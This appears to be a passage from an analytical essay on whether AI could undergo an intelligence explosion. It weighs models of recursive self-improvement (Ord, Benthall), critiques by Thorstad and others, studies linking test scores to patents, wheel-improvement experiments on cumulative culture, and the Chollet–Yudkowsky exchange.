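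He thinks the same could happen with the "time horizon", a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning. Even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at work whose quality no algorithm can rate. In Chalmers's terms, G could become infinite while H hardly increased.

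### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the next. But someone has to design, train and start using a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

If every round takes a year, there can be no singularity, because only seven rounds fit into seven years and each adds a finite amount, however large. In the example with r at 1.3, suppose A rises once a year by 0.5 × A^1.3. After six years, A reaches about 26, compared with 2,154 in the continuous version. After seven years, it reaches about 62, by which time the continuous version has already diverged. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the percentage gain rises every year.

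A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord uses an example that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

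A slower decline in the length of rounds is not enough. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into ten years and about 270 million into twenty, but no finite time is long enough for infinitely many. Ord proves that such a model has a singularity exactly when infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and A rises without limit over those rounds, so even huge gains per round cannot produce one if the rounds shrink too slowly.

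But a singularity in this sense need not be dramatic. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. If the unit is a year, A diverges after about 100.6 years, yet after 99 years it has gained only about 415. Growth without a singularity can also be very fast. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, with many of the same dangers.

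He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but this affects only a small part of the system, so he expects the benefits to run out quickly unless the model changes too. The lower limit on generation time therefore depends partly on factories, training runs and experiments, as the effect view would lead us to expect.

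Ord sketches how an explosion might then unfold. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first, and eventually it levels off. The ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, or something lower, such as the limits of silicon chips or of the available training data.

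If monthly growth keeps rising by ten percentage points, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability never diverges, but an observer could easily mistake the first part of this path for the approach to a singularity. Ord concludes that no stretch of data can show whether growth will lead to a singularity without strong assumptions about how the process will continue, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

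### When the gains shrink

Each round might also achieve less than the one before. If capability rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, it levels off at about 1.21 times its starting value. It reaches 1.18 times that value after three rounds, and all later rounds together add less than 3%.

Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If round n of improvement raises capability by 10%/n (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), capability eventually passes any level. Doubling takes more than 600 rounds, however, so the process would count as an explosion only if the rounds were extremely short.

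As Chalmers quotes him, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, called Chalmers's argument unsound because of diminishing returns, since a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, "will reach a limit". Chalmers answered that his definition excluded such a series because it required every machine to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ.

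That reply defends the logic of the argument, but the proportionality thesis, on which the argument rests, remains as doubtful as before. McDermott also held that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only to get slightly beyond human level. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods instead of pushing the first one to its limit. He admits he has no conclusive argument, but he would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation can do. Even if he is right and the limit is far above human level, the steps towards it could still be small.

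The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against sustained growth in machine intelligence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that growth will stay exponential or faster while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but the acceleration did not last.

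Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up only by spending vastly more on labour and capital. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same diminishing returns, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than from who works on them.

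This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but the growth equation already allows for that, as Thorstad acknowledges of several such models. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, ideas get harder to find at every step, yet A still diverges because each improvement increases the supply of researchers. The chip industry, by contrast, had to hire its extra researchers. To rule out an explosion on these grounds alone, a critic has to show that ideas get harder to find too quickly for the extra labour to offset.

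Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to accommodate in the model. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In self-improvement, the slow tenth might be building a chip factory or supplying electricity. This would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, however many AI researchers were available. It would still allow a tenfold speed-up before the limit was reached.

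Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Still, anyone who prefers the exponential scale has to show that skill at designing better AI follows it.

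Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is more damaging. That evidence is the supposedly small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made and resources were not yet scarce. Even if returns were high then, they could fall later, just as a child's rapid growth at two is a poor guide to her height at forty.

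Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, as his argument from G does, but Thorstad says the example would then fail for two reasons. Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, in which case they are not evidence that designers can produce better designers. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may also have been enormous, in which case the example would not be one of a small difference having a large effect.

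### Modelling a particular task

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) avoids the problem of measuring general intelligence by examining only prediction, a task that a self-improving system would need to perform. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of increase in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement.

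If the effort rises with the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays constant and linearly when recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and the effort equals its intelligence plus 1 from a human team. With recalcitrance fixed at 3, intelligence passes 44,000 after 30 years. If recalcitrance instead equals the system's intelligence plus 2, so that it still starts at 3, intelligence reaches only about 28 in the same period.

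To find out which case is realistic, Benthall asks how a system could get better at prediction. He assumes that it uses Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior, the probability a hypothesis had before any evidence came in, with new data. Such a system has four things to improve:

| What the system improves | Limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
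| Speed | What the hardware allows | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, since no system can improve it by reasoning alone |
| Data | None | Depends on the environment |

Benthall concludes that a system can improve only a little by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. Because it must get both from its environment, he considers an autonomous intelligence explosion unlikely, though he does not claim to have disproved one.

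A system may still be far from these limits. A program that takes a year to make a prediction might become a million times faster before it reaches the limit of its hardware. A company can also buy more computers and run more experiments between one system and the next.

Benthall's argument is strongest for data, because greater intelligence may not shorten the time needed to collect it. A system studying how a drug affects patients after five years can design a better trial or look for early signs in the blood, but to check whether those signs are reliable, it needs data from patients who have taken the drug for five years.

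## Studies of intelligence and inventiveness in people

Psychologists and economists have compared people's scores on mental tests with the patents they later obtained. The component view is a claim about what "intelligence" means, so these comparisons can support it only indirectly, by showing that people who reason well in general also tend to invent. Evidence that inventors have an ability that tests of general reasoning don't measure would support the separate-ability view. If the effect view is right, people with the same scores should invent at different rates, depending on their schooling and surroundings.

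### Test scores and patents in Finland

More than three-quarters of Finnish men do military service, and they take a two-hour intelligence test early in it, usually at about age 20. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues matched the scores to applications at the European Patent Office up to 2013. Their sample of about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984 included 4,754 inventors, defined as men named as inventors on at least one application.

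The test has verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial parts. Aghion and colleagues relied mainly on the visuospatial part, since schooling seems to affect it least. This part resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern.

Men who scored in the top 5% were much more likely than other men to invent something. They made up 19% of the inventors, which implies that about 5.1% of them invented something, compared with 1.1% of other men. After adjusting for age, region, and both parents' income, occupation and education, Aghion and colleagues found that a man in the top 5% was still 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent something than a man who scored a little below the middle.

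Yet the scores explain very little of the variation in who invents. All the measures together accounted for 1.7% of it, and the test score for about 0.8%. These percentages are low partly because inventing is rare. Being in the top 5% makes a man more than four times as likely to invent, but on the figures above it explains only about 0.6% of the variance, because 95% of top scorers never invent anything either. Test scores are still worth considering for an employer looking for inventors, even though most top scorers have never applied for a patent.

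Aghion and colleagues ran the same analysis for doctors and lawyers to check whether high scores simply lead to good careers of every kind. The test score accounted for 66% of the explained variation for inventors, but only 8% for doctors and 5% for lawyers, for whom parents' education mattered far more. The other parts of the test also predicted inventing. When the analysis included all three parts, scoring in the top 5% on visuospatial reasoning added 2.2 percentage points to the chance of becoming an inventor, compared with 1.9 for arithmetic and 1.5 for verbal reasoning.

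These results favour the component view, because scores on puzzles unrelated to machinery help predict who will invent. They do not show that every highly intelligent person can design machines, and most of the top scorers may never have tried.

The chance of inventing also climbs more and more steeply towards the top of the distribution. The researchers plotted it against percentiles, which exaggerates the steepness because equal steps in percentile cover much larger differences in score near the top. On the usual IQ scale, moving from the 50th percentile to the 54th takes about 1.5 points, while moving from the 95th to the 99th takes about 10. The graph is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that each further gain in intelligence brings a larger gain in inventiveness.

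### What spatial ability adds

Spatial ability is the ability to picture and manipulate objects in the mind, for example to see how a flat sheet of card will fold into a box. In *Creativity and Technical Innovation*, Kell, Lubinski and colleagues (2013) asked whether spatial ability helps to predict inventions once mathematical and verbal ability are known. They followed 563 people who had taken the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at age 13 in the late 1970s and had scored in the top 0.5% for ability. The children had also taken a test of spatial ability.

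More than 30 years later, the researchers looked up which participants had patents and which had refereed publications, which they divided into three classes. The mathematical and verbal scores together accounted for 10.8% of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. According to Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013), the researchers concluded that spatial ability contributes something to creativity that the usual tests for selecting students and employees don't measure.

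Because the children took the tests decades before the outcomes, their later success cannot have raised their scores. But the sample makes spatial ability look more important, relative to the other two abilities, than it would in the general population. The researchers chose the children for their SAT scores, so mathematical and verbal ability could vary less than spatial ability. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a score that explains 25% of the variance in an outcome across a whole population would explain only about 3% among people in the top 0.5% on that score.

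Kell and colleagues were also predicting which kind of achievement a person would have. A score that distinguished future engineers from future historians would explain some of the variance, even if it did not predict how good an engineer anyone would become. The 18.4% is therefore hard to compare with the 1.7% in Finland, where the outcome was whether a man had invented anything.

*Spatial Ability for STEM Domains* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2009) used data on about 400,000 American high-school students who were followed for more than 11 years. Spatial ability in adolescence helped to predict who would go into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The sample represents the wider population rather than only gifted children, but entering a technical career is a weaker sign of design ability than inventing something.

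In KQED's *Why We Need to Value Spatial Creativity*, one of the researchers writes that roughly 70% of students in the top 1% for spatial ability were not in the top 1% for either mathematical or verbal ability. This suggests that spatial ability is distinct from the other two but closely linked to them. If the three were unrelated, the figure would be about 98%. The other 30% of these students, who were also in the top 1% for mathematical or verbal ability, are about 15 times the share expected by chance.

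The results for spatial ability give the separate-ability view some support, since an exam in mathematics and language misses part of the ability inventors have. A defender of the component view can reply that spatial ability is also part of intelligence, and the CHC model includes visual processing. The exam would then be an incomplete test of intelligence, and design could still be part of intelligence.

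### Schooling, parents and neighbours

The effect view has more support when researchers consider people's experiences, such as education, as well as their innate ability. In Finland, a master's degree in a STEM subject raised a man's chance of inventing by about 10 percentage points, and a doctorate by about 22. Once Aghion and colleagues allowed for education, the advantage of being in the top 5% on the visuospatial test fell from 3.5 points to 1.6, and verbal scores no longer made a clear difference. The share of variance explained rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. Education accounted for 97% of the explained variance and the test score for 2%.

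These last figures understate the importance of test scores. High scorers are more likely to take advanced degrees, so some of the apparent effect of education is due to intelligence. Some is also due to ambition, because people who already want to invent things choose to study engineering. Still, years of learning how existing machines work very likely help people design new ones.

Family background might also explain the link between scores and inventing, since a home full of books and tools could improve both. Aghion and colleagues tested this by comparing brothers born within three years of each other, in a sample of about 82,000 men. The advantage of being in the top 5% fell only from 3.5 points to 3.2, so shared parents and a shared home cannot explain most of it. The comparison does not rule out the effects of things that differ between brothers, such as their friends, health and teachers.

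Even so, for most men, having a father in the top 5% of incomes rather than the bottom fifth was associated with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of inventing. For men with top scores, the increase was 2.1 points. Aghion and colleagues infer that Finland loses some potential inventors whose families cannot support them, even though its universities are free. Education may explain the difference, which was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for which high scorers had advanced STEM degrees.

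Educated parents might pass on inventiveness through their genes or through what they do for their children. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Parental Education and Invention*, a later study of 1.45 million Finns. They used distance to the nearest university, on the reasoning that living close to one makes a degree easier to get without making anyone more talented. They found that a parent's master's degree had a large causal effect on the child's chance of inventing. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s, as one would expect if good schools can replace some of what educated parents provide. The method works only if families near universities don't differ from others in some other way that affects inventing.

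Surroundings mattered in the United States too. Chetty, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America*, linked the patent records of more than a million inventors to tax records and, for some children, school test scores. Children from rich families were much more likely to become inventors, even compared with poorer children with similar mathematics scores. Children who grew up around inventors were also more likely to invent, especially in the same technology as those inventors.

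That match between childhood surroundings and later patents is among the best evidence for the effect view. General intelligence would not explain why a child from a town that makes medical devices patents medical devices instead of computer chips. The child has presumably learned something specific or met people who could help. General intelligence might explain why a child from a town of inventors becomes an inventor at all, since clever parents may move there and have clever children. A child can also need both exposure and intelligence to become an inventor.

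### Reasoning about tools and mechanisms

Damage to the lower part of the left parietal lobe, an area towards the back of the brain, can leave people unable to use familiar tools. In studies that Goldenberg and Hagmann began in 1998, patients who struggled with everyday tools also tended to struggle with unfamiliar mechanical problems, such as bending a wire into a hook to get something out of a box. Researchers at first thought that such patients had lost their stored knowledge of how to move a hammer or a saw, but that would not explain their trouble with unfamiliar problems, since nobody has a stored movement for a tool they have never held.

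Osiurak, Federico and colleagues, in *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area*, favour a different explanation, the technical-reasoning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people have a specific ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, based on mechanical knowledge they pick up by handling things. Someone with a stuck lid, for example, might recall how levers work, notice a spoon, and picture prising the lid up with it before reaching for the spoon. Under this hypothesis, area PF, a small region in the left parietal lobe, plays a central role, working with other parts of the brain.

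Osiurak and colleagues scanned 34 people in one experiment and 35 in another while they did four kinds of task:

- In the mechanical problems, people worked out how to move a red cube inside a glass box and then chose between two unfamiliar tools for doing it.
- In the psychotechnical problems, they chose which of two pictures showed the correct or more effective arrangement, for instance of a pulley.
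- In the pattern problems, adapted from Raven's matrices, they chose the option that completed a pattern.
- In the comic strips, they chose the likely ending of a story, which sometimes required understanding only the physical events and sometimes also a character's intentions.

Each task had an easier version for comparison. Left area PF was more active in the harder version of every task that involved physical events. The researchers found no such difference for the pattern problems, which instead engaged areas at the front of the brain. People with a stronger response in area PF to one kind of physical problem also tended to have a stronger response to the others.

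This is better evidence for a separate ability than the brain studies Cross cited, which were about spatial thinking in general. Osiurak and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the thickness of left area PF predicted scores on both technical and visuospatial tests, while the thickness of right area PF predicted only visuospatial scores. Technical reasoning may therefore differ from spatial ability as well as from abstract reasoning.

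The brain images are weaker evidence than they may appear. In comments published with the paper by Osiurak and colleagues, reviewers pointed out that area PF may have responded to the difficulty of the physical tasks. Osiurak and colleagues replied that the pattern task also had a harder and an easier version, and area PF did not respond to the difference. One reviewer answered that both versions of the physical tasks might use some more basic process that the pattern task doesn't need. Another noted that people gave an answer only at the end of each block of problems, so nobody knows how they did on the rest. Osiurak and colleagues acknowledge that area PF is also active in many tasks that don't involve physical objects, including language tasks.

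They find further support in a study of 245 people, in which tests of technical reasoning and abstract reasoning fell into separate groups. The study used varimax rotation, a factor analysis method that assumes the underlying factors are uncorrelated. It can therefore show that the two sets of tests belong to different groups, but not that the abilities behind them are unrelated.

Studying people with brain damage tests more directly whether an ability depends on a particular brain region, but strokes and injuries seldom affect only one ability. *Apraxia of tool use* (2013) tested 16 patients with damage to the left side of the brain on familiar tools, unfamiliar tools and their memory of what tools are for. All the patients also had aphasia, an impairment of language. The best evidence would come from patients who cannot solve mechanical problems but do well on pattern problems, and from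 others with the opposite difficulty.

The tasks are also very different from engineering. Bending a wire into a hook is a small act of design, but choosing between two ready-made tools in a few seconds is not. Designing a learning algorithm doesn't involve moving physical objects, and it may depend more on abstract reasoning than on the kind of thinking these experiments studied. A separate ability for physical mechanisms would therefore not imply a separate ability for designing AI.

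### What patents leave out

Patents are an imperfect measure of design ability. Someone who designs an excellent teapot may never patent it, and an engineer may work for a company that keeps its designs secret. A patent may also list someone who contributed little. The typical application in the Finnish data had two inventors, and one application had 14. The Finnish study also left out women because it had no test scores for them.

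Some patents are also much more valuable than others. Aghion and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using each man's number of patents, the number of later patents that cited his best invention, and whether he was among the most cited inventors, and they found similar results. This makes it less likely that high scorers merely produce more trivial patents, but the analysis still leaves out designers who never apply for one.

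These faults can bias the results in either direction. The data will understate the link between intelligence and design ability if many good designers have no patents, and overstate it if high scores help people get jobs at companies that patent a lot. A fairer test would give people with different scores the same design problem, tools and training, and have judges rate the results without knowing who produced them.

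### From people to machines

Correlations among people can miss abilities that matter for invention if nearly everyone has them. Nearly every Finnish conscript can read, so reading ability explains almost none of the variation in who invents, but a machine that couldn't take in written information would be at a great disadvantage. Almost every conscript has also spent 20 years handling solid objects. If designing machines requires that experience, a study of conscripts would not reveal it, because almost none of them lack it. An AI system could therefore match a Finnish inventor's test scores but lack abilities or experience that all Finnish inventors have and may rely on.

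Test scores may also mean something different for machines. A conscript who has seldom seen a pattern puzzle probably solves it by reasoning, and can use the same reasoning on other problems. An AI system might get the same score after training on thousands of similar puzzles. It would have what Chollet calls skill, without the general ability the test is meant to measure.

Technical reasoning and abstract reasoning may use different parts of the human brain, but a machine could do both with the same program. Flight also works differently in animals and machines, since birds use their wings for both lift and thrust, while most aircraft use separate engines for thrust. A division of labour in the brain is evidence about how people design, but it does not show whether a machine would need the same division.

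The studies are weakest as evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which concerns how much design capacity rises with intelligence. The Finnish study measured whether a man had invented anything, and the probability of that cannot exceed 100%, however intelligent he is. None of the 4,754 inventors designed a machine more intelligent than himself, so their patents don't show how much better a more intelligent designer would be at designing one.

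## Whether invention belongs to individuals or to cultures

An engineer who designs a new pump relies on steel grades, screw threads and equations developed by thousands of other people, most of them from earlier generations, though the patent may name only one or two inventors. She could not rediscover it all in a lifetime. On the strongest version of the effect view, machines come from accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation rather than from any single mind, and a brilliant person without these would invent very little. If so, a machine more intelligent than the engineer might design no better than she does unless it also had more knowledge, better tools or more cooperation from others.

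This view requires the distinction that Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw in *The intelligence explosion revisited* between "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much. Yet people can now fly and cure infections, so techne can evidently grow enormously while intelligence stays about the same.

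### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested part of this idea in Lille in a study published in 2019. A member of a rival research team calls their experiment "elegant" in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but placing some weight high up and towards the slope gives it a better start, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

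The 140 participants formed 28 chains of five. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person in the chain. In half the chains, people also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast.

In the 14 chains without theories, the average wheel speed on the last try rose about 18%, from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains had closed around 70% of the gap between the first person's speed and the maximum. People's measured understanding of the wheel did not improve. Each participant answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster, and the first people in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers while the last averaged 4.47.

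Written theories did not make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both physical principles, while 32 received one that covered a single principle and 18 received something irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

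The participants seem to have had useful hunches, as they favoured balanced wheels and wheels with more weight at the upper right, which are sensible places to look. But these hunches did not help them much on the test. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), research on bows made by the Hadza, a people who still live by foraging, also suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete causal understanding". This is a weaker claim than saying that it needs no understanding.

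### Whether the wheel requires technical reasoning

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon, who developed the technical-reasoning hypothesis, suspected the test was at fault. Each question had three possible answers (wheel 1, wheel 2 or no difference), and "no difference" was always wrong. Participants who assumed each answer would be right about equally often would lose a third of the marks. Someone who ignored "no difference" and guessed between the two wheels would average 5 out of 10, more than the Lille participants scored.

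The Lyon team built its own wheel, wrote new 24-question tests without the misleading option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased as the wheel got faster. That removes the best evidence that improvement happens without understanding, but it does not show that understanding caused the improvement, because people may come to understand a good wheel by spending five tries with it.

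In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested whether people copy blindly or use technical reasoning to reconstruct what they see and so converge on good solutions. As their title indicates, they favour reconstruction. Blind copying would not explain how an apprentice who glimpses half of a knot can often work out the rest.

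In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the multiple-choice test rose only slightly and had no clear relation to wheel speed. But when the researchers graded people's written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four, and better theories went with faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but answered questions about comparing them. Their own result is also hard to interpret, because people inherited both theories and wheels, so both could have improved along the chain without either causing the other.

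A stronger method is to change what people can reason about instead of measuring afterwards what they understood. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two experiments that did this with 900 people in total. One group adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Another moved four sliders that followed the same physics, without knowing that a wheel was involved. For a third group, each slider setting had a randomly assigned payoff, so there was no pattern to discover. The table shows how much the average payoff rose with each generation.

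| What participants could use | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical wheel with a pattern | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Abstract sliders with a pattern | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Abstract sliders without a pattern | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

Payoffs rose even when there was no pattern to understand, because people kept the settings that had paid well. Among those with abstract sliders, a pattern raised payoffs by about 11 pence in the first experiment and 4 in the second, mostly by giving the chains a better start. Much of the advantage in the first experiment came from luck, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always roll. The second experiment removed the benefit of symmetry, and the pattern still helped. Seeing a physical wheel made no clear difference in either experiment.

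These results support the effect view, since selective copying can improve a design by itself. They also count against the separate-ability view, because people did just as well when they could not use a special ability to reason about physical objects. But people can only copy what works if something already works. In the first experiment, about a third of the lopsided wheels rolled, so random tries often succeeded. But almost every random arrangement of a computer chip's parts would do nothing, which would leave people with no small successes to build on.

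Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has copied a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the usual materials run out. AI researchers often face changed conditions, because a training method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Högberg and colleagues also point out that the wheel experiments could not test for invention, because they gave everyone a finished wheel with four things to adjust and so left no room for it.

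### The collective brain

In 2016, Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich proposed that a society acts as a "collective brain". On their account, inventions come mainly from lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas, and small improvements. How often these happen depends on how many people share ideas, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much they differ. They see a brilliant inventor as someone who happens to bring together many of the society's ideas.

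Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found some support for this in a computer game in which people made virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. They did best when information was easy to get and the population was large but only partially connected. Individual reasoning was still important for producing innovations.

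The best-known historical case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps a few thousand. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. In 2004, Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average change in skill per generation is:

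−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and β is how much the results vary. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does better. If α is eight times β, skill declines in groups of fewer than about 1,700 people and grows in larger ones. A population could therefore lose a craft even if nobody became less intelligent.

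The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this explanation. He argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their circumstances, and that foragers' toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of running short of food than on population size. Others have suggested that giving up fish was sensible because seals and other fatty foods were better sources of energy. The Tasmanian case alone can't show which explanation is right, because the island's environment and its connections to other people both changed. The model shows how isolation could destroy knowledge, but it doesn't establish that this happened in Tasmania.

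### Chollet and Yudkowsky on situated intelligence

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, whose later definition treats skill as a product of intelligence, used the effect view to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that civilisation, not any individual, will create superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

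Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without patterns, and ours has many. For example, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule instead estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so it can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. A person can also notice a repeating sequence, such as one head followed by two tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Some methods are therefore more general than others in our world. This defeats the appeal to the theorem, but it does not show that a general method would learn machine design quickly.

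Chollet also pointed out that a human brain might not survive in an octopus's body, and that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that human children have nearly always had other people around, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. He added that needing some experience is different from needing a great deal, and that a machine might need three days where a person needs thirty years. This is a fair reply to the claim that an explosion is impossible, but how long a machine would need depends on how quickly it can collect data.

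Chollet asked why people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world if brains matter so much. Yudkowsky thought this comparison covered too small a range. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. By the same reasoning, someone who saw the cleverest chimpanzees fail to build rockets could conclude that no human could reach the Moon.

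The chimpanzee comparison shows that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible. But it supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because people differ from chimpanzees in culture as well as in brains. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no rockets, so better brains were not sufficient for spaceflight, though they may have been necessary.

Yudkowsky gives his best examples in response to Chollet's claim that an AI, like a human, could not build a better AI by itself. The program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and in three days surpassed human Go players, who had accumulated knowledge over many generations. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a game where they coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. A single mind can therefore beat a large team, which makes the gap between individuals and teams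 in Good's argument look less serious.

But both games have fixed rules and clear results, which design usually lacks. Kasparov had also learned from generations of chess players before he faced the crowd. AlphaGo Zero did not draw on the culture of Go, but it still relied on the culture of AI research for its learning algorithm and chips.

Chollet also argued that our environment, not our brains, limits progress, and that civilisation has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster and had computers but could not do new physical experiments. He suggested that progress might become only 50 times as fast, which would still be dramatic. That figure assumes only about 2% of the work has to wait for something other than thinking. A bigger bottleneck, of the kind Thorstad describes, would reduce the gain.

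He also cited the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence against linear progress. However, the economy grows partly because it gains more workers and machines, so its size does not directly measure how well people solve problems. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has made roughly linear progress recently, and blamed bureaucracy. If he is right, AI researchers might avoid the slowdown, but they will face it too if science has slowed because the remaining problems are harder, as Thorstad argues.

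### Raising someone else's intelligence

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a New Yorker essay of March 2021. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes it as a careful examination of the idea that programs could design better versions of themselves without end. Chiang observed that people with very high IQs have not learned to raise anyone else's, even though helping someone with a low score should be easier than creating a genius. He believes that recursive self-improvement does happen, but in civilisation as a whole. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries mostly agrees with that point but rejects the essay's overall conclusion.

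Chiang's observation is good evidence that high intelligence does not automatically bring the ability to increase intelligence. It is weaker evidence about software, because programmers routinely copy a program, alter the copy, compare it with the original and undo the change if it fails, and nobody can do this with a brain. Yudkowsky likewise notes that every newborn has to learn from scratch, while a machine could copy what another has learned.

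People can quickly alter any of the billions of numbers in a language model, but they rarely know which alteration would make it more intelligent. They usually improve models by training them, which takes data and computing power. They can experiment on a copy so that a failed attempt leaves the original intact, but somebody still has to think of a change worth trying.

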